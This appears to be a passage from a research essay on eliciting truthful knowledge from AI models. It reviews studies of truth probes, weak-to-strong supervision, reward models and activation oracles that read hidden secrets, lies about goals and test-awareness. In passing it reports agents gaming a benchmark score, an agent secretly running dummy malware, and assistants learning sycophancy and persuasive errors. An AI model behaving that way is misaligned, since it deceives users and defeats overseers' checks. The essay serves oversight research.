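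The methods did worse on political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Only combinations of many probes avoided this, and they failed a similar test on comments from a news site. The prompt in that test asked about sexual explicitness, but the answers matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

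A method whose answers match the professor's opinion behaves somewhat like a human simulator, although its training never rewarded agreement with anyone. Imitation can therefore appear without flawed labels if someone's opinion is the most prominent feature in the activations. But the researchers knew which features to look for, because they had planted them or had a second set of labels for them, and they would have missed a feature that nobody suspected.

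Another challenge is a training set in which nearly every example is safe, as it would be for a vault that thieves seldom reach. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands from an AI agent that was either doing its assigned task or secretly downloading and running dummy malware. A method's score was the chance that it rated a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons scored above 0.75. That probe wasn't trained on the sequences, so their balance couldn't affect it. It scored 0.87 on the model with 70 billion parameters but 0.67 on the one with 8 billion.

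Even 0.87 is hard to interpret, because a weaker model had written at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A detector that recognized only the weaker model's commands would score 0.58 + 0.42/2 = 0.79 without using any information about malware.

The last challenge mixes questions that have answers with questions that don't. The dataset combined solutions to math problems with political opinions, and a good method should be confident about the first and unsure about the second. Let $G$ be a method's truth scores on the math and $P$ its scores on the opinions, with averages $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$. The measure of relative confidence is

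$$\frac{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}.$$

If the scores on both kinds of question have the same average and variance, this is 50%. If the variance on opinions falls to a tenth of the variance on math, it rises to about 91%. Every method scored below 60%, including some that were good at ranking the math solutions. Bootstrapping ended up labeling all the politically liberal answers as correct.

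No method did well on all three challenges. Combining several probes, or combining unsupervised training with easy labels, helped only sometimes. Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that fine-tune the whole model, and their models had to answer without reasoning in text first, so other methods might do better. They also warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no true answers to check against.

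### Labels that a model writes for itself

An earlier study had been much more encouraging. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on labels that it had written itself. Their method, *internal coherence maximization*, searches for the set of labels $D$ with the highest value of

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{the other labeled examples}\big)-I(D).$$

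The sum is large when the model can easily predict each label $y_i$ from all the others, which suggests that the labels express one concept. Labeling everything "true" might also make the sum large, so $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labeled true. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms.

The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if $U$ goes up, and sometimes if $U$ goes down, though less often as the search continues. The table compares the accuracy of models trained on the resulting labels with that of two alternatives.

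| Task | Trained on the model's own labels | Trained on reference labels | Consistency-based probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this math solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | Not reported |

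The reference labels are correct answers except in the third row, where they are single human judgments. The "truth" in that row is the majority vote of four people, so a model could get a perfect score by simulating the majority. On the misconceptions, a simulator of well-informed people would do as well as a direct translator.

The blog posts are a better test, because people are bad at guessing a blogger's sex from a post, and the researchers know the answer from what the bloggers reported about themselves. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time, so a model that reached 80% can't have been limited to what those annotators would say. But sex is an ordinary human concept, and a model trained on a lot of text by men and women has had plenty of chances to learn how it affects their writing.

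Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which the method should fail. The task was to pick the better of two poems, where a poem counted as better if it mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing about "which poem is better" suggests the sun. The method finds a concept the model already associates with the question, which may not be the one people want.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) connects coherence with simplicity. When the pretrained model assigns the prior probabilities, the most coherent behavior is also the one with the shortest description. According to the paper's theory, such methods succeed when the model's prior closely approximates the process that produced the data. For a model of human text, a widely shared mistake may be nearly as coherent as the truth, like the consistent false rule in Krestnikov's experiments. Bootstrapping,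 whose labels are about as accurate as those from internal coherence maximization, showed the same weakness when it settled on one side's politics.

### A weak model as the supervisor

Much of this work goes back to the 2023 experiments of Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, who used a small language model to stand in for the fallible human. They trained the small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. If the student is more accurate than its supervisor, they call the result *weak-to-strong generalization*.

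They also trained a copy of the large model on true labels, to see how well it could do. The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{large model trained on true labels}-\text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the large model trained on true labels 80%, the PGR is 50%. A student that perfectly simulated its supervisor would have a PGR of zero.

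| Task | What counts as true | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | The benchmark's answers | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best move | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% with some closer in strength |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply | Human preferences | About 10%, almost never above 20% |

The students nearly always beat their supervisors, so they didn't simply learn to simulate them. But they did copy some mistakes. One sign is that in all three settings, the student's agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 70 questions out of 100 and the student gives the same answer on 80, they must share at least 10 of the 30 mistakes, even if they agree on all 70 correct answers.

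The student copied more of its supervisor's errors as training went on. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every training example once. It was learning the supervisor's errors as a general pattern instead of memorizing particular labels. When the researchers used true answers to decide when to stop, the PGR on language benchmarks was about 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training, and 10 points higher than when they stopped at the student's best match with the supervisor's labels. The vault's builders would not have the true answers, so they could only use the supervisor's labels to decide when to stop.

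Later studies found the same problem. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical bounds that also suggest training for too long is risky. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that after wrong labels are thrown out, the remaining questions may be worse to learn from, so the student does poorly on hard questions. Improving both the labels and the questions raised the PGR on math problems to as much as 100% for some models.

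Burns and colleagues reduced copying by rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers. Their loss was

$$(1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),\,f_w(x)\big)+\alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),\,\hat f(x)\big),$$

where CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities fits another. Here $f$ is the student's prediction, $f_w$ the supervisor's, and $\hat f$ the student's own prediction rounded to a definite yes or no. If the student is fairly sure that a label is wrong, the second term makes it surer. With the smallest supervisor and largest student, the median PGR on the language benchmarks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. This works when the student's own first impression is closer to the truth than the label is. A student whose first impression was what people would say could become more confident about that instead.

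In 2026 Anthropic reported on attempts to raise the PGR. Two researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and recovered 23% of the gap between a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Claude agents then raised this to 97% in five more days, with 800 hours of combined work. According to The Decoder, there were nine agents, each with its own work environment, a shared forum and access to an evaluation server. The Decoder also wrote in its headline that the results "vanished in production." Anthropic notes in a technical post that the agents also found unexpected ways to game the score. The 97% PGR may therefore partly reflect methods fitted to one benchmark, and the vault's builders would have no benchmark with true answers to fit their methods to.

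### Predictable and unpredictable mistakes

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can have very different effects on a student. Burns and colleagues showed this using linear probes on a set of science questions. The supervisor was a probe that could use only some of the model's features, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce any answer the supervisor gave. The student copied most of the supervisor's errors and was hardly more accurate.

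They then replaced those errors with the same number of random ones. These had no pattern for the student to learn, and it became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to a supervisor's systematic ones, the student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been without the random errors. It had learned only the systematic errors, as we would expect of a human simulator trained on careless labels.

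In another test, the researchers flipped a fixed share of the true labels in different ways. When they flipped the labels of the longest questions, the student learned the pattern much faster than it learned a weak model's errors. When they flipped labels at random, the student often kept improving throughout training.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding the weak model's verdict to every prompt, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct," and then asking what the student thought. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 80% to 4.6%, which is within the margin of error of zero.

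This is the closest of their experiments to a reporter that already contains a good model of the labeler. It is harsher than the real problem, since the student only had to copy a word from the prompt, whereas a human simulator has to work out what a person would say. But it shows that students scored highly in the other experiments partly because the weak model's answers were hard to predict. Burns and colleagues were surprised to find that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of other, smaller models, at least with limited training data. Human errors could be easier for pretrained models to fit, since their training text contains many of them.

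Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain part of this mathematically. Suppose the student can represent only some functions. We can split the supervisor's error into a part $e_{\text{in}}$ that the student can represent and a part $e_{\text{out}}$ that it can't. For a simple linear student, the average squared errors are

$$\text{supervisor}=\|e_{\text{in}}\|^2+\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2,\qquad \text{student}=A+\|e_{\text{in}}\|^2,$$

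where $A$ is the error the student would make even with true labels. The student inherits $e_{\text{in}}$ in full and filters out $e_{\text{out}}$.

In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two different worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. We get these figures by splitting the 5 into parts of 4 and 1, with $A=2$. The student does well when it can't represent the larger part. A very capable reporter could represent almost any error a person makes, so this kind of filtering wouldn't help it much.

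The theoretical result seems to conflict with the finding that larger students copied fewer errors, but it covers linear students, and other factors can also keep a student from copying. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual explanations for weak-to-strong gains, including greater capacity, stronger regularization and early stopping. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes another, that the student and supervisor know different things. This could explain how a student that starts at 60% accuracy can learn from a supervisor at 70% and reach 75%.

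Li and Cai also prove that unlabeled data can't always show which supervisor to trust. They construct two worlds that look identical to anyone without true labels. Training the best student requires giving the first of two supervisors a weight of 5/8 in one world and 3/8 in the other. Comparing supervisors also can't reveal a mistake they share. Even a few true labels help, but the builders need them on questions where the shared mistake matters, which for the vault are the scenes that fool everyone.

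### From easy questions to hard ones

A supervisor can also be flawed because it can label only easy questions. Its labels are correct, so the student has no mistakes to copy. Experiments with this kind of supervisor test whether the student uses what it knows on questions harder than any it has seen labeled.

The evidence is mixed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports a less hopeful result than *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. It divides the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, based on models' performance, and finds that training helped less the further apart the training and test levels were. This held from easy to hard and from hard to easy, and across model families and sizes.

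Burns and colleagues had seen something similar in chess. They trained models on puzzles below a certain difficulty rating and tested them on puzzles rated 2000 or higher. The models improved on puzzles well beyond the training range, often up to a rating of 1500 or more, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. A model that gets worse must have had some ability that it no longer uses. This is more worrying for the vault than ordinary ignorance, because correct labels on easy questions can teach a model to answer hard ones below its ability.

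Neither study shows that a model started to imitate people on the hard questions. If a person labels only easy questions and gets them all right, the labels don't show what mistakes that person would make on hard ones. To test whether a model imitates the person, researchers would also have to collect the person's wrong answers to the hard questions and check whether the model repeats them.

### Models trained to err on cue

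Mallen and colleagues trained 96 "quirky" models, one for each combination of 8 language models and 12 sets of questions. The models answer correctly for "Alice" and make systematic errors for "Bob." Bob's errors follow rules that a careless person might use, such as assuming that a region's largest city is its capital or that a sentence containing "not" or "never" must contradict the one before it.

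The models are useful for testing *supervised truth probes*, which learn from labeled examples to read the truth from a model's activations. A simple probe's weights are the difference between the average activations for true statements and for false ones. In the most demanding test, the researchers trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice's name in the prompt, and then applied them to the hardest quarter, with Bob's name. This resembles training a reporter on scenes people understand and then relying on it when the model's output is false.

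Mallen and colleagues scored the probes with a version of PGR. The floor was a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, which rated a true statement above a false one 53% of the time. The ceiling was a probe trained on true answers to hard questions with Alice's name, which did so 87% of the time.

| Probe | What it learned from | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on paired statements | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 75% |
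| Difference of averages on paired statements | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 72% |
| Consistency-based | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Consistency-based | All questions, including Bob's hard ones | 15% |

The best probe rated true statements above false ones about 79% of the time, although the model was answering falsely and nobody had labeled questions that hard. Without the jump in difficulty, the same kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap. In the last row, the additional questions made the probe much worse, which is surprising because learning from hard questions without labels is supposed to be the advantage of consistency-based probes.

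Prompt wording also affected the results. For one of the models, Mistral 7B, mixing templates lowered the consistency-based probe's score from 67% to about zero, while logistic regression on paired statements fell only from 87% to 83%. Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's errors without reading off the right answer. They recorded the probe's normal outputs on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95.

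These results are encouraging for direct translation, because a simple probe trained on clean, easy labels kept tracking the truth where the model's own answers didn't. But the researchers had also trained the model to give Alice's correct answers, and that training encouraged it to compute the truth and keep it in a form close to an answer. A predictor trained only to forecast video hasn't been trained to give correct answers about diamonds. The experiment also used topics like capitals and arithmetic, so it can't test a predictor whose concepts are unfamiliar to people.

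An image experiment by Burns and colleagues goes a little further in that direction. The students were vision models that had learned from images alone, without labels or text, and the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. A linear probe on one of these models reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true labels, so AlexNet's labels recovered about 42% of the performance gap (PGR). The student outperformed its supervisor even though human labels had not shaped the vision model's concepts. But the task was to name ordinary objects in photographs, so the model probably already had features close to the human categories.

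Burns and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a language model on flawed labels can make the truth easier to read from it. A linear probe trained on true labels was right 72% of the time on the original model, and a new probe trained the same way was right 78% of the time after they fine-tuned the model on a weak supervisor's labels. Fine-tuning on true labels gave 82%. So a reporter that copies some human errors may still contain a usable representation of the truth, although finding it in this experiment required true labels.

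### Reward models and human approval

A *reward model* learns to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Developers then train an assistant to produce answers that score highly. If $r(a)$ is the score that the model gives to answer $a$, its predicted probability that a person prefers $b$ is

$$P(b \text{ preferred to } a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(b)-r(a))}}.$$

Suppose that people choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 70% of the time. A reward model trained to predict their choices minimizes its loss by scoring the wrong answer higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$. The reward model is therefore meant to simulate people's evaluations, and it differs from a judge of truth wherever people systematically prefer an error.

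Assistants trained with human feedback do show such preferences. They tend to agree with users' misconceptions, which Sharma and colleagues studied in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Mallen and colleagues think heavy reliance on human feedback is the likely cause. Wen, Zhong and colleagues examined a related effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). According to Canavan and colleagues' summary, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a model more convincing to people without making it more accurate.

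That is roughly what the argument about human labels predicts, but the evidence is about the assistants, and a reward model is only one influence on them. Pretraining text, which contains a lot of polite agreement, may be another. The people giving feedback were also often judging answers that someone with more time could have checked, so these studies don't show what happens when nobody can tell that an answer is wrong.

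Burns and colleagues got their lowest PGR, about 10%, on chatbot preferences. They raised it by 10 to 20 percentage points by first training the student to predict the chatbot conversations as plain text, without the human preferences. When they also used true labels to decide when to stop training, it reached 30% to 40%. But the true labels in this task are the human raters' preferences. A student with a PGR of 100% would predict human approval very well, so a high score wouldn't be evidence of honest translation.

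The same difficulty affects newer attempts to train reward models without human labels. Wen and colleagues used a version of internal coherence maximization to label 5,000 pairs of replies, then trained a reward model for Claude 4 Sonnet on those labels. An assistant trained with this reward model did about as well on average as one trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on math and code. These scores came from another reward model, which Anthropic uses in production. If that model gives high scores to convincing errors, an assistant could score well by making them.

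Harris and colleagues explain why models so easily learn to make agreeable errors. A simple rule such as "agree with the user" can account for many flawed ratings, so it lowers the loss a lot while adding little complexity. Their method describes the evaluator to the model during training, including the evaluator's weaknesses, so that the model can attribute the bad ratings to the evaluator instead of adopting the rule. After training, the developers describe an ideal evaluator. As with labels tagged with the judge who gave them, the model might then imitate a person who is merely harder to fool.

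## Models trained to read another model's activations

A linear probe answers one fixed question, such as whether a statement is true. The vault's owner wants a reporter that can answer any question asked in ordinary language, and researchers have built language models that come close to this. One model, the *reader*, receives activations from another, the *target*, and answers questions about them. The target corresponds to the predictor, and the reader to the reporter.

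### Putting the answer in the prompt

Training a reader takes activations paired with correct answers to questions about them, but nobody can look at a list of activations and write down what it means. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, get around this by deciding in advance what the activations should contain:

1. OpenAI's model o1-preview writes an instruction, the *control*, such as "Imagine you are a pirate."
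2. It adds an ordinary user message, the *stimulus*, and a reply that follows the instruction. If the user asks what color the sky is, the reply might be "It be blue, matey."
3. It writes questions and answers about the assistant's behavior. For "How will the assistant speak?" the answer is "Like a pirate."
4. The target processes the text, and the researchers record its activations at a middle layer.
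5. The reader starts as a copy of the target. The researchers insert the recorded activations at its lowest layer, add the question, and train it to produce the answer.

If the reader always received the activations for the control instruction, it could learn only to pick out the word "pirate". Pan and colleagues therefore sometimes give it only the activations for the later words. These still carry traces of the instruction, because a language model's activations for each word depend on the words before it. The full dataset has 16,732 examples about goals, personas and information in the prompt.

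In one test, the target played one of 25 scientists. The reader received only the activations for the user's messages, while GPT-4 received the messages and the replies. The reader's answers identified the scientist almost 19 percentage points more often than GPT-4's. In the 2026 version of the paper, Pan and colleagues report that accuracy on this test rose from 12% with a 1-billion-parameter model to 92% with an 8-billion-parameter model.

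The reader was clearly using the activations, but the scientist's name was in the target's instructions, so the reader may have recovered an earlier part of the prompt rather than something the target had inferred. The training answers also came from o1-preview, so a reader could fit them perfectly by predicting what o1-preview would write. Because o1-preview had access to the hidden instruction, it was in the same position as the vault operator who labels her own tricks.

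### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on about a million examples. They combined LatentQA's questions with yes-or-no questions about texts, including whether a statement is true, and with a task that needs no labels, in which the reader sees the activations for a few words and predicts the words just before or after them. To insert a recorded activation $v$, they add it to the reader's own activation $h$ at a placeholder word:

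$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

This scales $v$ to the same length as $h$, so only its direction matters.

Some tests used target models that another group, Cywiński and colleagues, had trained to keep a secret. Twenty of these models gave hints about a word such as "moon" without saying it. The oracle was trained only on activations from the original model, which had not been taught a secret. It still named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for reading activations. On a test with hidden instructions encoded in the prompt, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, however, a method that only prompted the target did better than the oracle.

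### Where a correct answer can come from

If the target is given a basketball player's name and the reader correctly answers that he plays basketball, the reader may have found the sport in the target's activations. Or it may have recovered the name from the activations and supplied the sport from its own training, a shortcut known as *text inversion*. It could also have guessed the answer from the question alone.

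Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish between these explanations in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*. They call information *privileged* if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not from its input or by prompting it. Their first test covered six kinds of fact, such as countries' currencies and athletes' sports. A reader trained by the LatentQA method averaged 64%, and so did an ordinary copy of the same model that was given the text and the question but no activations. With a second model, the copy without activations averaged 68% and the reader averaged 61%.

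Pan and colleagues had reported about 70% for their reader on the same kinds of fact, compared with 38% for linear probes. The comparison by Li and colleagues suggests that this advantage could come from the reader's existing world knowledge.

A reader isn't given the target's input text, so Li and colleagues also tested whether enough of that text could be recovered from the activations. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the target's activations, then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary model, which again averaged 64%. Reconstructing the text is therefore enough to explain the reader's results, though this doesn't prove that the reader was doing so.

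### Facts that only the target knows

A cleaner test uses facts that the reader can't know and the text doesn't contain. Li and colleagues invented people, gave each a country, a favorite food and four other attributes, and trained the target on their biographies. They then gave the target a text about one of these people and asked the reader for that person's attributes. In the first version of the dataset, the attributes fit the person's name, so guesses based on stereotypes were often right. In the second they shuffled the attributes, and in the third they made up both the names and the attributes. The table gives averages over the six attributes.

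| What the target learned | Model without activations | Reader trained by the LatentQA method |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the name | 15% | 33% |
| Shuffled attributes | 1% | 4% |
| Made-up names and attributes | 0% | 0% |

The reader did well only when the answers could be guessed. When it read a target trained on the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotyped attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned.

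Li and colleagues also tested the reverse case by training the reader on a made-up world that the target had no information about. A faithful reader should have scored zero, but this one scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute. Some of those answers may have been right by chance, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. Even so, the reader could only have learned those values from its own training.

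These results don't rule out privileged information in general. Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of the shuffled test with 100 invented people. Their oracles for open models scored about 14%, compared with 5% for readers without the oracle training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 35%. They also note that linear probes reached only 25% on a related dataset. So readers may score poorly partly because the activations don't hold the facts in an easily readable form.

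### Identical words, different states

Another control keeps the words the same and changes the information the target has. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave a target math problems in two versions, one complete and one missing a key fact. They found phrases that appeared in the target's reasoning on both versions, such as "That means we only need to". An oracle that reads more than the words should answer differently for the two versions. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same answer for both versions about whether information was missing, and it never identified the missing fact. This might be because the target itself did not detect that anything was missing.

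The same researchers also found evidence that oracles do read activations. They pushed a target's activations toward the concept "pirate" so slightly that its text hardly changed. Another language model that read only the text found nothing unusual, but the oracle detected the change. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders (2026)* reports a similar comparison with three secret-keeping models made from one original. All three processed the same user message, but the reader gave different answers for each and named another model's secret at no more than 2.8% of positions in the text.

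A simpler control is to ask the reader the same questions without giving it any activations. Jakkli and colleagues did this with Qwen, a Chinese model that avoids certain political topics. Their reader revealed the censored facts about as readily without activations as with them, and sometimes more readily. It was a version of Qwen, so it had already learned these facts, and its training as a reader seems to have weakened its censorship.

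Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to make text inversion less useful during training. They had a language model split the target's reasoning into an earlier and a later part, then write questions about the later part that would be hard to answer from the earlier text but plausibly answerable from its activations. Together with other improvements, this raised the oracle's score on their tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. On narrow tasks, specially trained oracles could match linear probes but never clearly beat them.

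They also trained a model on the text instead of the activations. In an early run it did about as well as the oracle, though they don't consider this strong evidence. The comparison is hard to interpret because the text-only model was a copy of the target, so it can compute much the same activations when it reads the same text.

### How this resembles a human simulator

A reader that relies on text inversion works much like a human simulator. It recovers what the target saw and reasons from that, ignoring what the target concluded. But it gives its own conclusion instead of a person's, so it is one of the reporters that reason on their own. In the shuffled test, for example, its mistakes came from associations it had learned in training. Because it learned them from human text, a person shown the same names might have made many of the same guesses.

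The difference matters most when the reader starts as a copy of the target. In the vault example, a human simulator would recover the video and conclude that the diamond is safe. A copy of the predictor could recover both the plan and the video, repeat the predictor's reasoning, and infer that a screen is in front of the camera. It would reach the right answer without reading it from the original predictor's activations. But its builders would still have to train it to report that conclusion instead of what a person would believe, so they would face the original problem again in the reader.

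### What a reader learns to leave out

Readers can also fail for reasons that have little to do with guessing. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that already had a secret word. Surprisingly, such an oracle was worse at reading its own target.

| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the target's secret word |
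|---|---|
| The original model, which had no secret | 94% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% |

These figures are for the targets that gave hints most freely, so an oracle could sometimes have guessed the word from a recovered hint. That doesn't explain why training an oracle on the same secret made it so much worse. Probes could still find the word inside the failing oracle, so the information had reached it. Plausibly, the oracle learned to ignore the word's traces because they were present throughout training but didn't help answer the training questions. *Activation oracles significantly underperform* reports the same problem with odd behaviors. An oracle trained from a model that already had an odd behavior rarely identified that behavior.

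This is a concern for the vault because its builders may have only one predictor and no earlier version they know to be free of the problem. If the predictor always represents something that no training question covers, the reporter could learn to leave it out of its answers.

The wording of a question can also affect the oracle's accuracy. In *Committed Before Reasoning (2026)*, an oracle had to say whether a model was going to recommend walking or driving. It was correct 2 times out of 16 when asked an open question about the model's answer, and 11 times out of 16 on the same activations when the question named the two options. A wrong answer may therefore mean only that the question was unlike those in training.

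An oracle with good average scores can also miss most of a model's lies. *Telling FIBS (2026)* tested an oracle on eight models that lied about hidden goals. The oracle usually rated lies as more suspicious than honest answers, with scores from 0.80 to 1.00, where guessing gives 0.5. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged only 2% of honest answers, it caught 18 of one model's 282 lies.

### Descriptions that can rebuild the activation

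All these oracles need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this with two models. The first turns an activation $h$ into a written description $z$. The second, $R$, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average error,

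$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2,$$

so a description is good if it lets the second model recover the activation. No one has to know what the activation means.

This closely resembles the contest proposals that would reward a reporter for helping a second AI guess the predictor's activations. The Alignment Research Center objected that the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text did become garbled while reconstruction improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries in which Claude guesses what a language model would be thinking about as it read a given text. The first model therefore starts by imitating another AI's guesses. These summaries alone account for 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raises this to 60–80%. When the researchers paraphrased the final descriptions or translated them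 into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse, so it probably didn't depend much on a private code.

The descriptions still contain many false details, such as quotations that aren't in the text, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Their broad themes are more reliable. Anthropic reports that AI auditors examining a model with a hidden motive found the motive 12–15% of the time with these descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them. But the describing model had started as a copy of the audited one, so some of its information about the motive may have come from its own parameters rather than from the activations.

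### Facts that nobody planted

Researchers can score a secret-word test because they chose the word. The secrets are ordinary human ideas, such as a moon or a favorite food. A reader that finds them can report something that isn't in the text, which a pure text inverter can't do. It might still fail on a fact that the target had worked out and no person knew, like the effect on transistors in the vault example. The researchers or their AI assistants knew the answers to all its training questions, so it got no direct practice with such facts.

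Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closest to testing a belief they couldn't check when they studied whether Claude suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. The descriptions mentioned a test on 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, but on less than 1% of real conversations. Making test prompts more realistic generally reduced these mentions or left them equally frequent. This is useful evidence that the descriptions follow the belief, but the researchers had to know which changes should make Claude more or less suspicious. The vault's owner can't make a similar prediction about a form of tampering she has never heard of.

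Li and colleagues suggest comparing models whose training data end on different dates, so that the target's data cover events missing from the reader's. Researchers would not have to plant those facts, but they would still need to know them to score the answers.
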